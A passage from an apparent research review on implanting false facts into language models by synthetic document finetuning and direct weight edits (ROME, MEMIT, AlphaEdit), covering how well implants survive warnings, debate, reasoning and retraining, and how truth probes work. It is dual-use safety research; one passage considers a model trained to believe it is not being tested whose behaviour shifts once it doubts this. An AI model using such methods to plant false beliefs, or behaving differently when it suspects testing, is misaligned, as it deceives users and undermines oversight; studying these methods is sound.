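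Some plausible facts also take hold poorly, in some cases because of the method used. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever fact appears in a tag in its prompt. For events after the cutoff, this method did worse than SDF on every test of whether the model used the fact. They attribute this to the model having no knowledge of such events and therefore citing the prompt as its source, which their scoring counts as a failure. Having no earlier memory of an event makes it easier to implant through documents, but apparently makes it harder for a model to present a fact from its prompt as its own knowledge.

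Documents that change what a model says about a subject may not change how it behaves in later tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, used SDF to teach models about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. The documents shifted the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but did not change their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in later tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The effect weakened as the questions moved further from the original topics, but it carried over to a later task that measured gender bias.

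These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that SDF affected practical tasks in every category except the egregious one, but the two teams implanted different kinds of content. A model that has absorbed the false baking temperature can put that number straight into an oven's program. Information about factory farming settles what a model should do only if the model gives some weight to animal welfare, and training on documents can supply the information without changing that weight. The ICML experiment did not vary plausibility, so it is not evidence against the plausibility gradient. It suggests that a plausible subject is not enough for broad uptake, and that a practical task reveals an implanted fact best when the fact directly determines the right answer.

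## Whether direct weight edits depend on plausibility

Most of the evidence on plausibility so far comes from synthetic document finetuning (SDF). If locate-and-edit methods were also less effective at implanting implausible claims, the plausibility gradient would look less specific to learning from documents.

### How ROME writes in a new answer

Other methods of directly editing weights are based on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model on 1,000 facts it knew and added noise to its input at the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%. They then restored the original activity in one place at a time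 to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring activity in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name worked especially well, and most of that effect passed through the layers' feed-forward networks, which process each token separately.

A feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first produces the key, a vector k that here represents the Space Needle. The second, W, turns the key into the value, a vector Wk that carries what the model has learned about the Space Needle. ROME changes only W, in one layer.

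ROME first finds the key by running the model on several short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the resulting keys.

Next, ROME looks for a value that would make the model answer "Paris". The weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts a trial value z by gradient descent, repeatedly changing it in the direction that lowers a loss:

L(z) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P_z(new answer | xⱼ + p) + D(P_z(· | q) ‖ P(· | q))

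Here p is the prompt, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and each xⱼ is one of N random texts placed before it. P is the original model's probability, and P_z is its probability when z replaces the layer's output at the end of the subject's name. The first term is small when the new answer is likely. The second term compares the model's predictions with and without z after a neutral prompt q, "The Space Needle is a", using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. This term penalises values of z that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

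Finally, ROME takes the best z as the new value v and writes it into the weights:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

W′ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the new value minus the old one, divided by a single number. C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia, and including it reduces the change along directions that are common in other subjects' keys. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the edit is called "rank-one". Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, however far v is from the old value.

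### Why an absurd answer is no obstacle

The first term of the loss does not measure whether the new answer makes sense. To implant "A cat is a kind of plant", the optimiser changes z in whatever way raises the probability of "plant". The procedure includes no step that compares the claim with what the model has learned about cats.

A low starting probability doesn't weaken the gradient either. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If P is the answer's probability, the slope of −log P with respect to the answer's score has size 1 − P, so it is almost 1 for an answer with a one-in-a-million probability and only 0.1 for an answer at 90%.

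Plausibility can still matter in two ways. First, a less probable answer needs a larger increase. Raising an answer from one in a million to 95% takes an increase of 16.8 in log-odds, while raising it from 10% takes 5.1. ROME's optimiser takes at most 20 steps, so it is more likely to run out of steps on an improbable answer. It stops early if the loss reaches 0.05, which guarantees the new answer an average probability of at least 95% across the random texts. Second, an implausible edit can change how the model completes the neutral prompt. A model that calls a cat a kind of plant will probably also complete "A cat is a" differently, and the second term of the loss penalises that change. This term should interfere much less with a false claim about the Space Needle's city.

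In practice, the optimiser rarely fails to make the false answer more likely than the true one. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false facts whose answers generally start out less likely than the true ones. GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability in 22% of cases before editing and in 100% afterwards, with an average margin of 97.9 percentage points after editing. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the false answer was more likely in 99.9% of cases after editing, with an average margin of 99.4 points.

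These results show that ROME can overcome a low starting probability, but they barely test egregiously false claims. The researchers drew each false answer from the answers to the same kind of question, so the edits claim that Pierre Curie's field was medicine or that Liberty Island is in Scotland, but nothing as implausible as a cat being a plant.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands together. It also finds each new value by gradient descent, but spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). In each layer it adds

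Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to the weights. K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the gaps between the values that the layer should return for them and the values it returns now. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly to protect old associations, typically 15,000. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the researchers applied ROME 10,000 times in a row. The facts in that test were true, however, so it says little about implausible ones.

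ROME forces the layer to return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over new and old associations. For a single edit, MEMIT's formula moves the layer's output a fraction a/(1 + a) of the way to its target, where a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. That fraction depends on the subject's key and not on the new answer, so for a given subject, a larger required change leaves a larger error. If improbable answers need larger changes, MEMIT will leave them further from their targets, even though nothing in the method measures plausibility.

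AlphaEdit gives old associations stricter protection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and allow only changes that satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, so that the layer returns the same values for those keys as before. They do this with a projection matrix Π, which removes from any proposed change the part that would affect the protected keys:

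Δ = RK₁ᵀΠ(K₂K₂ᵀΠ + K₁K₁ᵀΠ + I)⁻¹

K₂ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve, and the identity matrix I keeps the change small. The protection is approximate because the researchers ignore directions that the protected keys barely use. After 2,000 CounterFact edits applied in sequence to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME.

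AlphaEdit preserves a layer's outputs for a set of protected keys, which mainly encode subjects. If a subject's key closely resembles the protected ones, the method can do little to change the layer's output for it, whether the new answer is plausible or absurd. Well-known subjects could therefore be harder to edit, and an experimenter might mistake this for resistance to implausible claims.

### The early test of perplexing facts

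Ge and colleagues tested directly whether a claim's probability before an edit predicts the edit's result. They edited GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four methods on each: ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, and LoRA, which trains low-rank adapters. They used 2,000 facts from CounterFact and 198 from their own chains of categories.

For each fact they compared perplexingness, the negative log-probability of the new answer before the edit, with what they call ineffectiveness, the same quantity after the edit. A positive correlation means that answers which were less likely before the edit tended to remain less likely after it:

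| Method | CounterFact: GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Category chains: GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| LoRA | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| ROME | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.38 | −0.02 |

All the results are statistically significant except those for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J with the category chains. Ge and colleagues conclude that claims that are more perplexing to a model are harder to edit into it.

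The strength of the relationship varies widely, though. Perplexingness accounts for about 80% of the variation in the strongest case (0.89 squared). For ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, it accounts for less than 1% in CounterFact, and a correlation that small is significant only because there were 2,000 edits. The two locate-and-edit methods therefore support the conclusion much less strongly than fine-tuning and LoRA do, at least on the category chains.

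MEMIT's correlations on the GPT-2 models are about twice ROME's or more. We would expect this if MEMIT leaves larger changes less complete, while ROME writes in the full value. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-J, where neither method shows much correlation.

Ge and colleagues also compared changes at the specific level (a British Shorthair is a dog) with changes at the abstract level (a cat is a plant). The abstract claims ended up significantly less probable than the specific ones after edits with MEMIT on either GPT-2 model or with ROME on GPT-2 XL. They report no significant effect for fine-tuning and LoRA, but they tested only whether the specific edits did better. On the GPT-2 models, the p-values for these two methods were between 0.96 and 0.99, which in a one-sided test means that the difference ran the other way. Fine-tuning and LoRA apparently made the abstract claims more probable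 than the specific ones, although the abstract claims had started out less probable. A deeper conflict with the model's knowledge does not seem to have obstructed those edits.

### What a correlation between log-probabilities can show

A high correlation between perplexingness and ineffectiveness does not mean that the less plausible edits failed. Suppose two invented methods each edit three claims:

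| Probability before | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.005 |

The correlation is almost exactly 1 for both methods, but method A succeeded on every claim, while method B failed on two of three. With method A, the least plausible claim ended up only slightly less certain than the others. Method B raised the log-odds of the least likely claim the most, by 8.5 compared with 4.6 for the most likely claim, but the least likely claim still ended lowest.

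A method that changed nothing would also produce a correlation of 1, because every probability would stay the same. The very high correlations for fine-tuning and LoRA could therefore mean that the training was too weak to change the original order, and not necessarily that the models resisted absurd claims in particular.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many edits failed. Ge and colleagues report correlations and scatter plots but no failure rate. They chose log-probability because it is more fine-grained than accuracy, but it can also make differences between very successful edits look like differences between success and failure.

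The original ROME tests help fill the gap, since Meng and colleagues used CounterFact on the same three models. In GPT-2 XL, the false answer led by 97.9 points on average, so the lead was below 50 points in at most about 4% of edits. In GPT-J, the limit is about 1%. Ge and colleagues used different software, so their edits may have worked less well. If they worked about as well, almost all of the less plausible CounterFact edits succeeded and were only slightly less certain.

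Near-perfect success might also explain GPT-J's weak correlations, because perplexingness has little variation to predict when nearly every edit reaches the maximum. This explanation is simpler than Ge and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-J may store and process such knowledge differently. They also found that GPT-J assigned higher probabilities to the false claims in the category chains before editing, so its edits had to raise them less.

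All of this concerns the next word after the edited prompt. It doesn't show whether the model used the claim anywhere else.

### What happens away from the edited prompt

Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with questions that do not simply repeat the edited sentence. It performed poorly in all four categories of false facts, including the subtle falsehoods and false events that SDF implants well. Often it implanted one detail or consequence of a story without the rest. When asked whether a master's degree in finance should require psychology courses, the SDF and prompted models both cited the invented Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring, while the AlphaEdit model discussed both sides at length without mentioning it.

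The researchers also tested whether AlphaEdit just needed more edits. A rewrite is an instruction to replace an old answer with a new one, and they generated many different rewrites of each claim instead of one. The scores did not consistently improve. If too few edits had been the only problem, the extra rewrites should have helped at least with the more plausible facts.

The method may be a poor fit for stories because a story makes many claims about the same subject. If the keys for those claims are nearly the same, the layer can return only one value for all of them, which has to be a compromise between values optimised for different answers. More rewrites would add more values to reconcile.

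These results don't show whether plausibility affects how well AlphaEdit works, because it failed on almost everything and so had little room to do worse on egregious facts. Higher scores for events after the knowledge cutoff wouldn't settle this either, since the unedited model already favours the false version of many of them. Slocum and colleagues also say that they changed the feed-forward network's up-projection matrix, which is normally the first one, whereas AlphaEdit is designed to change the second. This is probably a slip in the description, but if they did edit the wrong matrix, it could explain much of the failure.

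An independent critique, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems with much simpler facts. It compares editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input makes a network give a chosen output. Both are searches for the smallest change that produces the desired result, so editing may create a shortcut, such as a bare association between a name and an answer, instead of changing what the model has learned about the relation between them.

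To test this, they used nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to make 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. In one example, the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux becomes English. They then asked the edited model to complete both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and the same sentence ending in "is not". The percentages below show how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the new answer:

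| Dataset | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 98.2 | 69.4 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 96.7 | 60.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 77.5 | 6.2 |

On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited models seldom gave the new answer after "is not", so Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. Some of the apparent failures on the other datasets may not come from the edit. For example, Darrieux's mother language is in fact not English, so an unedited model might complete the negative sentence in the same way.

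That objection doesn't apply to the reverse experiment. The researchers edited the model with "is not English" and then gave it the positive sentence. On Multi-CounterFact, the model edited with AlphaEdit still answered "English" 83% of the time. This is unsurprising because a language model reads from left to right, so its activity at "Darrieux" cannot depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. Both versions of the edit therefore use the same key, and both optimise a value that makes "English" more likely, with no example in the loss where "English" would be wrong.

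In the second test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to label the edited statement true or false. After AlphaEdit edits on Multi-CounterFact, the model produced the new answer 86% of the time but labeled the statement true only 31% of the time. For MEMIT, the figures were 93% and 37%. Most of the other scores were also much lower on the true-or-false test than for producing the new answer, although the EMMET method scored higher on the true-or-false test on two of the datasets.

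After SDF, models show a similar gap between producing an answer and endorsing it when the implanted fact is egregious. With direct edits, the gap appears even for claims that contradict no basic knowledge, such as that a French actress's first language was English.

Some edits do spread further. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. Across CounterFact, the false answer was more probable than the true one on 96% of paraphrased prompts. Both results could reflect a shortcut. The paraphrases contain the same subject and call for the same answer, and a strong association between Liberty Island and Scotland could lead to Scottish lakes without the model having learned where the island is. Later work has also found that edited models can revert to the original answer in particular contexts.

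### Plausibility or general shallowness

Direct edits depend somewhat on plausibility, mainly in how probable the new answer becomes on the edited prompt. The effect is modest for ROME and larger for MEMIT on the GPT-2 models, and almost absent for both methods on GPT-J. Even if the model has no tendency to reject implausible claims, the effect could arise because the optimiser has to raise an implausible answer from a lower starting probability, and because MEMIT balances new facts against preserving old associations.

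The best explanation of the results on prompts other than the edited one is that the edits are generally shallow. They often fail to carry over even when the claim is plausible, so they can't show whether an absurd claim would carry over less well. Liu and colleagues did not vary plausibility, and Slocum and colleagues' scores were too low to show a clear trend across plausibility levels. A better experiment would use single-sentence claims that suit the editing format, vary their plausibility while keeping the subjects equally familiar, and measure the change in log-odds on new questions as well as the edited prompt. Until someone runs it, any argument that models resist implausible facts in particular must rely mostly on results from SDF and prompting.

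## When an implanted fact gives way under reasoning or challenge

A model can learn a false claim easily and lose it just as easily. High scores on ordinary questions show that the model has learned the claim, but not that the claim will persist. To measure persistence, researchers have to test whether the model's answers change under pressure, such as a warning, an argument or a long period of reasoning.

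### A warning, a critique and a debate

Slocum and colleagues challenged their 24 false facts in three ways. They used the same open questions and judge as in the unchallenged test, so that any drop in the score would reflect the challenge.

The mildest challenge was a warning in the system prompt that the researchers had just trained the model on something false. The prompt also instructed the model to answer according to what it actually believed, using common sense and first principles. For the critique, the researchers showed the model an answer that agreed with the false claim, said that a different language model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what exactly was false. The model then answered the original question again. In the debate, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to convince the model that the claim was false.

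| Challenge | Model trained with SDF | Model given the claim in a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Slightly fewer false answers | Substantially fewer false answers |
| Critique | Usually misses the falsehood, except in the least plausible facts | Substantially fewer false answers |
| Debate | Mostly keeps the claim | Often abandons the claim |

AlphaEdit also scored poorly under challenge, but it had implanted so little in the first place that there was not much to lose.

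Among the SDF models, plausibility made the clearest difference under critique. The critique greatly reduced false answers about egregious facts but had much less effect on the others. The warning reduced false answers only slightly.

One likely reason for the difference is that the critique states the claim, while the warning does not identify which belief to suspect. This would also explain why system prompts that argued for egregious facts lowered their uptake in SDF models, since those prompts stated the claims too, even though they did not challenge them.

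The critique question may exaggerate the effect, because its wording assumes that something in the text is false. The Kansas model responded with a muddled objection to a side detail, which suggests that models look for some fault when asked to find one. A useful control would be to ask the same question about true passages. In some cases, models also found more errors when the researchers attributed the text to another model rather than to the model itself.

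The comparison between SDF and prompting is not quite fair, because a prompted model has the false claim in its input and an SDF model does not. This makes the claim easier for the prompted model to identify when it is warned about false information. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not truly change what a model believes. They are probably right, but some of the gap between the two methods may come from this difference.

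The debates are the hardest to interpret. In the published debate with the SDF model about Kansas, Claude never mentions that voters rejected the amendment. It argues instead that a margin of 52 to 48 was too narrow to trigger an immediate abortion ban. That does not expose a contradiction, because a simple majority decides such a vote. The SDF model replies with details from its training, such as high turnout in rural counties, and still treats the amendment as passed after the last turn. Against similar arguments, the prompted model eventually concedes that its account is "problematic", but it never says that the amendment failed, although it did state the real result when the researchers used the warning or the critique. At least in this example, the debate seems to measure how well a model withstands pressure rather than whether it can recognise a sound objection.

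### Using the inverse-cube law without endorsing it

The inverse-cube law of gravity is the clearest example of a model answering with a claim it still rejects. In the universe context, Isaac Newton discovered that the force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r³ and published the law in his *Principia* in 1687. The real law has r². Doubling the distance between two planets cuts the force to a quarter under the real law and to an eighth under the false one.

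After training on documents about this world, Llama 3.3 70B used the cubic formula to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to critique a text containing the formula, it correctly identified the formula as false. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the same split, rejecting the law when it was shown the true and false accounts together. Prompting, like SDF, produced low side-by-side scores for egregious facts.

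We can describe this as a difference between using a claim and endorsing it. A model uses a claim when its answer to another question depends on it, and endorses the claim when it judges it to be true. People also separate the two. For example, a navigator can calculate a ship's position as if the stars moved around the Earth, without thinking that they do. But the navigator knows that this is a convenient fiction, and nothing in the gravity model's physics answers suggests that it is treating the implanted claim as one.

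There are at least two explanations for the split. One is that the model compares the law with everything else it has learned, such as the orbits of planets, and finds a conflict. The other requires no comparison. The synthetic documents contain many passages that apply the cubic law and probably few that weigh it against the real one. Training would then change how the model completes a physics problem more than how it completes a fact-check, for which it could still rely on its original training. The model's reasoning might help distinguish these explanations. Under the first, it should mention the conflicting facts, while under the second it might just state the correct formula.

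In either case, the critique did not change the gravity model's weights, so in a new conversation the model would presumably use the cubic law again. It is therefore misleading to say that the critique made it lose its belief. Unlike the Kansas model, which both used and endorsed its claim, the gravity model used the cubic law but never endorsed it. This difference would matter to a safety team that had trained a model to believe that nobody was testing it. If the model used that claim without endorsing it, its behaviour could change as soon as it considered whether the claim was true.

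### Contradictions and contrary evidence

Slocum and colleagues also confronted models with real facts that contradicted the implanted claims. The SDF models did not abandon the claims. They often argued that both the facts and the claims could be true, vaguely citing the need for a "nuanced understanding". The claims also persisted when a question was surrounded by two to ten distracting questions or provocative statements, a technique that can weaken shallow training. This is evidence that SDF does more than create a response triggered by certain keywords.

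Contrary evidence had a much larger effect. The researchers wrote the beginning of a response in which the model searched the web and found the complete true account, then let the model continue. The SDF models gave far fewer false answers. But in the opposite test, the original Llama, without SDF training, found the false account. For most kinds of fact, it adopted it about as often as the SDF models had adopted the true one.

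A model that drops an implanted fact after a web search may just be following the document it found, as it would follow a false one, rather than recovering its original knowledge. Search results had the most effect, statements by a user had less, and the same account in a system prompt had the least.

### Longer reasoning

A model might also abandon a false claim on its own, if it reasons long enough to notice a problem. Slocum and colleagues tested this by implanting six facts in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that can reason at length before it answers. The egregious facts were the 450°F cakes and the "ignore below" comments. The subtle ones concerned Roman concrete and how fast Antarctica's bedrock would rise if its ice sheet collapsed. The false events were the Kansas vote and a US drug advisory committee's unanimous vote in favour of an ALS treatment.

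They lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking.
- They gave instructions for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis.
- They asked the model to think for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They fixed the number of reasoning tokens, cutting off traces that ran over and preventing short ones from ending.

In every case, they also told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted anything else.

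None of the four methods consistently reduced uptake on open questions in any of the three categories. Longer reasoning made little difference on the side-by-side test either. One of Qwen's answers described 350°F as the common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F as the conclusion.

The model switched between the false and true versions in at most about 10% of its reasoning traces. It usually switched to the true version on egregious facts and to the false version on more plausible ones. We would expect this if reasoning pulled the model towards whichever version fitted better with the rest of its knowledge, but there were few switches to judge from.

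This experiment is a weak test of whether reasoning can overturn an egregious fact. The inverse-cube law was not among the six facts tested, and the two from its category are among the least egregious in the full set. To correct a baking temperature, a model has to remember recipes, because little else it knows rules out 450°F. A reasoning model could find many more contradictions with an inverse-cube law.

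The researchers also stopped the reasoning at about 1,200 tokens, because Qwen only repeated itself beyond that point. The result therefore doesn't cover models that can benefit from longer reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little incentive to question their own beliefs, and that future training might change this.

Extra reasoning had very little effect in this experiment, so the low side-by-side scores on egregious facts are more likely to come from showing the model both accounts and making it choose than from giving it room to reason.

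### Direct edits that revert or fail in reasoning

Much weaker challenges can undo facts implanted by locate-and-edit methods. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one in certain contexts. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but goes back to Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

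The opening text was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that included it. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model responded after edits from a version of CounterFact. The second column gives the percentage of edits that succeeded on the plain prompt, and the columns after it give the percentage of cases in which the old answer came back.

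| Method | Edit succeeded | Reverted after summary | Reverted after repetition | Reverted after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 73 | 68 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49 | 31 | 29 |

These percentages overstate how often edits revert in general, because Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases that had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or a third method, MEND.

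To find the mechanism, they examined the residual stream, the running vector a model keeps for each token, which every layer adds to. They ran the edited model with and without the opening text, then copied vectors from the run with the text into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying early-layer vectors at the end of the subject's name made the new answer less likely. The old answer did not become much more likely there, so the opening text seems mainly to have interfered with recall of the new one. Copying later-layer vectors at the end of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

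Xie and colleagues traced this second effect to certain attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. When they switched off the most important heads in the Llama model edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore contribute to the effect, but the old answer was still more likely without them.

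ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change feed-forward layers but not attention heads, which can still bring in the old answer. Xie and colleagues argue that the heads' weights encode the original knowledge. But their opening texts all name or describe the old answer, so the heads might partly be copying it from there. Even an untrained Llama readily followed a false account it found in a search. Opening texts about a third, unrelated answer would help separate copying from memory.

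Xie and colleagues varied the editing method and the opening text, but not the plausibility of the new fact. Their example suggests that an edit can revert even when the new fact is plausible. The edit replacing Biden with Trump reverts even though it brings the model up to date.

An older benchmark, ReCoE, shows a different kind of failure. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, January 2024) introduced it as a set of about 5,000 questions that require a model to compare, sort, count, add or subtract. For example, the Chicago Blackhawks have won more Stanley Cups than the Pittsburgh Penguins. The researchers change the supporting facts so that the Penguins have won more, edit those facts into a model, and check whether it reaches the new conclusion.

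The models were from the Llama-based Tülu family and had up to 33 billion parameters. Both fine-tuning and MEMIT scored badly, close to zero on some kinds of question. The edited models often failed to recall the relevant facts, and those edited with MEMIT frequently produced incoherent reasoning. Neither failure means that a model considered a fact and rejected it. Hua and colleagues varied the editing method, model size and type of reasoning, but did not compare plausible edits with implausible ones.

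### Reasoning that explicitly rejects an edit

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, found something closer to rejection in models that accept images as well as text. One of these models, Vision-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. They showed it a photograph of the Central Library at UNAM, Mexico's national university, and an edit stating that the institution was Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the library in its reasoning, explicitly rejected the edit and then gave the original answer.

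A standard measure of editing success would have missed this. It feeds the model the desired answer piece by piece and checks whether the model predicts each next piece, so the model never writes any reasoning. Huang and colleagues instead let the models answer freely. They counted an edit as successful only if the answer matched it and a second model judged that the reasoning relied on it.

The rejection was easiest to observe when the researchers put the edit in the prompt. They asked about a new photograph of the same subject and compared cases in which the image was compatible with the edit to cases in which it contradicted it:

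| Model | Success with a compatible image | Success with a contradictory image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% | 6.1% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% | 10.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the drop occurs only in models that can actively reason against an edit. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no built-in step-by-step reasoning, followed the edits even less often than Vision-R1. A model apparently does not need to write out its reasoning to reject an edit, although doing so makes the rejection visible.

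Their results for LoRA, which changes the weights, support their claim better. A contradictory image lowered success by 30 percentage points in Vision-R1 and by about 5 in each of the other two. However, LoRA also destroyed the format Vision-R1 uses for its reasoning, so that drop is hard to interpret.

This experiment comes closer to varying plausibility than the other work on direct edits, but it varies whether an image in the prompt contradicts the edit. Huang and colleagues count an image as contradictory if it contains text naming the original subject, such as a poster for *Apollo 13* when the edit says *Primary Colors*, or if it shows the wrong kind of thing, such as a cartoon when the edit names a real person. An edit about a film poster isn't absurd in itself, but the image is evidence against it, and the model usually answers according to the image.

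Training can also reverse this behaviour. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 examples, a third of which acknowledged a conflict with the image and then followed the edit. With relevant edits retrieved for each question, the model succeeded on 96.9% of the contradictory cases. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly train text models to reason from edited facts retrieved by a search system. They report better results than with direct edits, but they also compare methods rather than degrees of plausibility.

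### The dispute over brittleness

Before most of these results existed, researchers disagreed about how well implanted beliefs would survive reflection. After Wang and colleagues published their SDF work in April 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that the implanted falsehoods would be brittle. Kulveit compared the models to party members in the Soviet Union, who learned the claims in *Pravda* and repeated them at the right moments, perhaps without believing them. A model might likewise give false answers while having learned, at some deeper level, that the documents sounded synthetic. On later reflection, it might recognise many of the claims as lies.

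Sam Marks, a co-author of both main SDF studies, replied that SDF trains the model on documents that resemble web pages, rather than training a chatbot to recite claims, and that the model then carries the claims over into conversation by itself. Marks added that when researchers told models about the technique and asked for the truth, the models could not identify which of their beliefs were synthetic. Marks accepted that this evidence could be misleading and that the question was still open.

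Kulveit doubted that implanted beliefs would stay stable as models became better at examining their own thinking, because models also absorb common misconceptions from ordinary text and can sometimes be guided to doubt them. Kulveit agreed that experiments would have to settle the question.

The later results of Slocum and colleagues support Marks's view on most of the plausible facts and Kulveit's on many of the egregious ones. They also weaken the idea that recognising a document as synthetic protects a model from it. The original Llama rated the training documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers. Adding a description of the SDF method to a trained model's system prompt did not reduce uptake either.

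Kulveit's point about more capable models remains open, and behavioural tests may not settle it, because a capable model could recognise the test. Another participant in the discussion proposed a stricter standard, in which researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, train it to tell 50 of them from true ones, and see whether it could then identify the other 50. If it could, the model would have retained some general sign of which facts were false, even if its answers had never revealed this.

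### Persistence under later training

Warnings, debates and reasoning leave a model's weights unchanged, but further training could remove an implanted claim permanently. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a student project by Le-Cascarino, has a suitable design for studying this. It implants beliefs with SDF, then tries to reverse them, and tracks throughout how well the model distinguishes the true version from the false one.

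To test the effect of plausibility, an experiment of this kind would have to start with plausible and implausible claims with the same uptake. Even then, the implausible claims could disappear first without the model rejecting them. Suppose that a plausible claim has log-odds of −1 before SDF and an egregious one has −10, and that training raises both to 2, a probability of 88%. If later training undoes half of each change, the plausible claim falls to 0.5, or 62%, and the egregious one to −4, or about 2%.

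A challenge in conversation could have the same effect if it temporarily weakened the influence of the synthetic documents. To test whether models resist egregious facts in particular, researchers would therefore need to measure how far each claim's log-odds move under pressure, as well as whether the answer changes.

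## Whether the model represents an implanted fact as true

A model that only acts as if an implanted claim is true can give the same answers as one that has accepted it. Researchers have therefore also examined the insides of models to see whether implanted claims are represented in the same way as facts learned from ordinary text.

### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token, as a vector of several thousand numbers. They then fit a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true.

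The simplest version takes its weights from a difference of means. If μ_T is the average vector for the true statements and μ_F the average for the false ones, then

w = μ_T − μ_F

p = σ(wᵀa), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here, a is the vector for a new statement, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and p is the probe's probability that the statement is true. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new statement at (1.8, 3) is (0.8, 2) from the midpoint, so wᵀa is 1.6 and p is 0.83. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements. Logistic regression, the other common choice, adjusts the weights to classify the training statements as well as possible.

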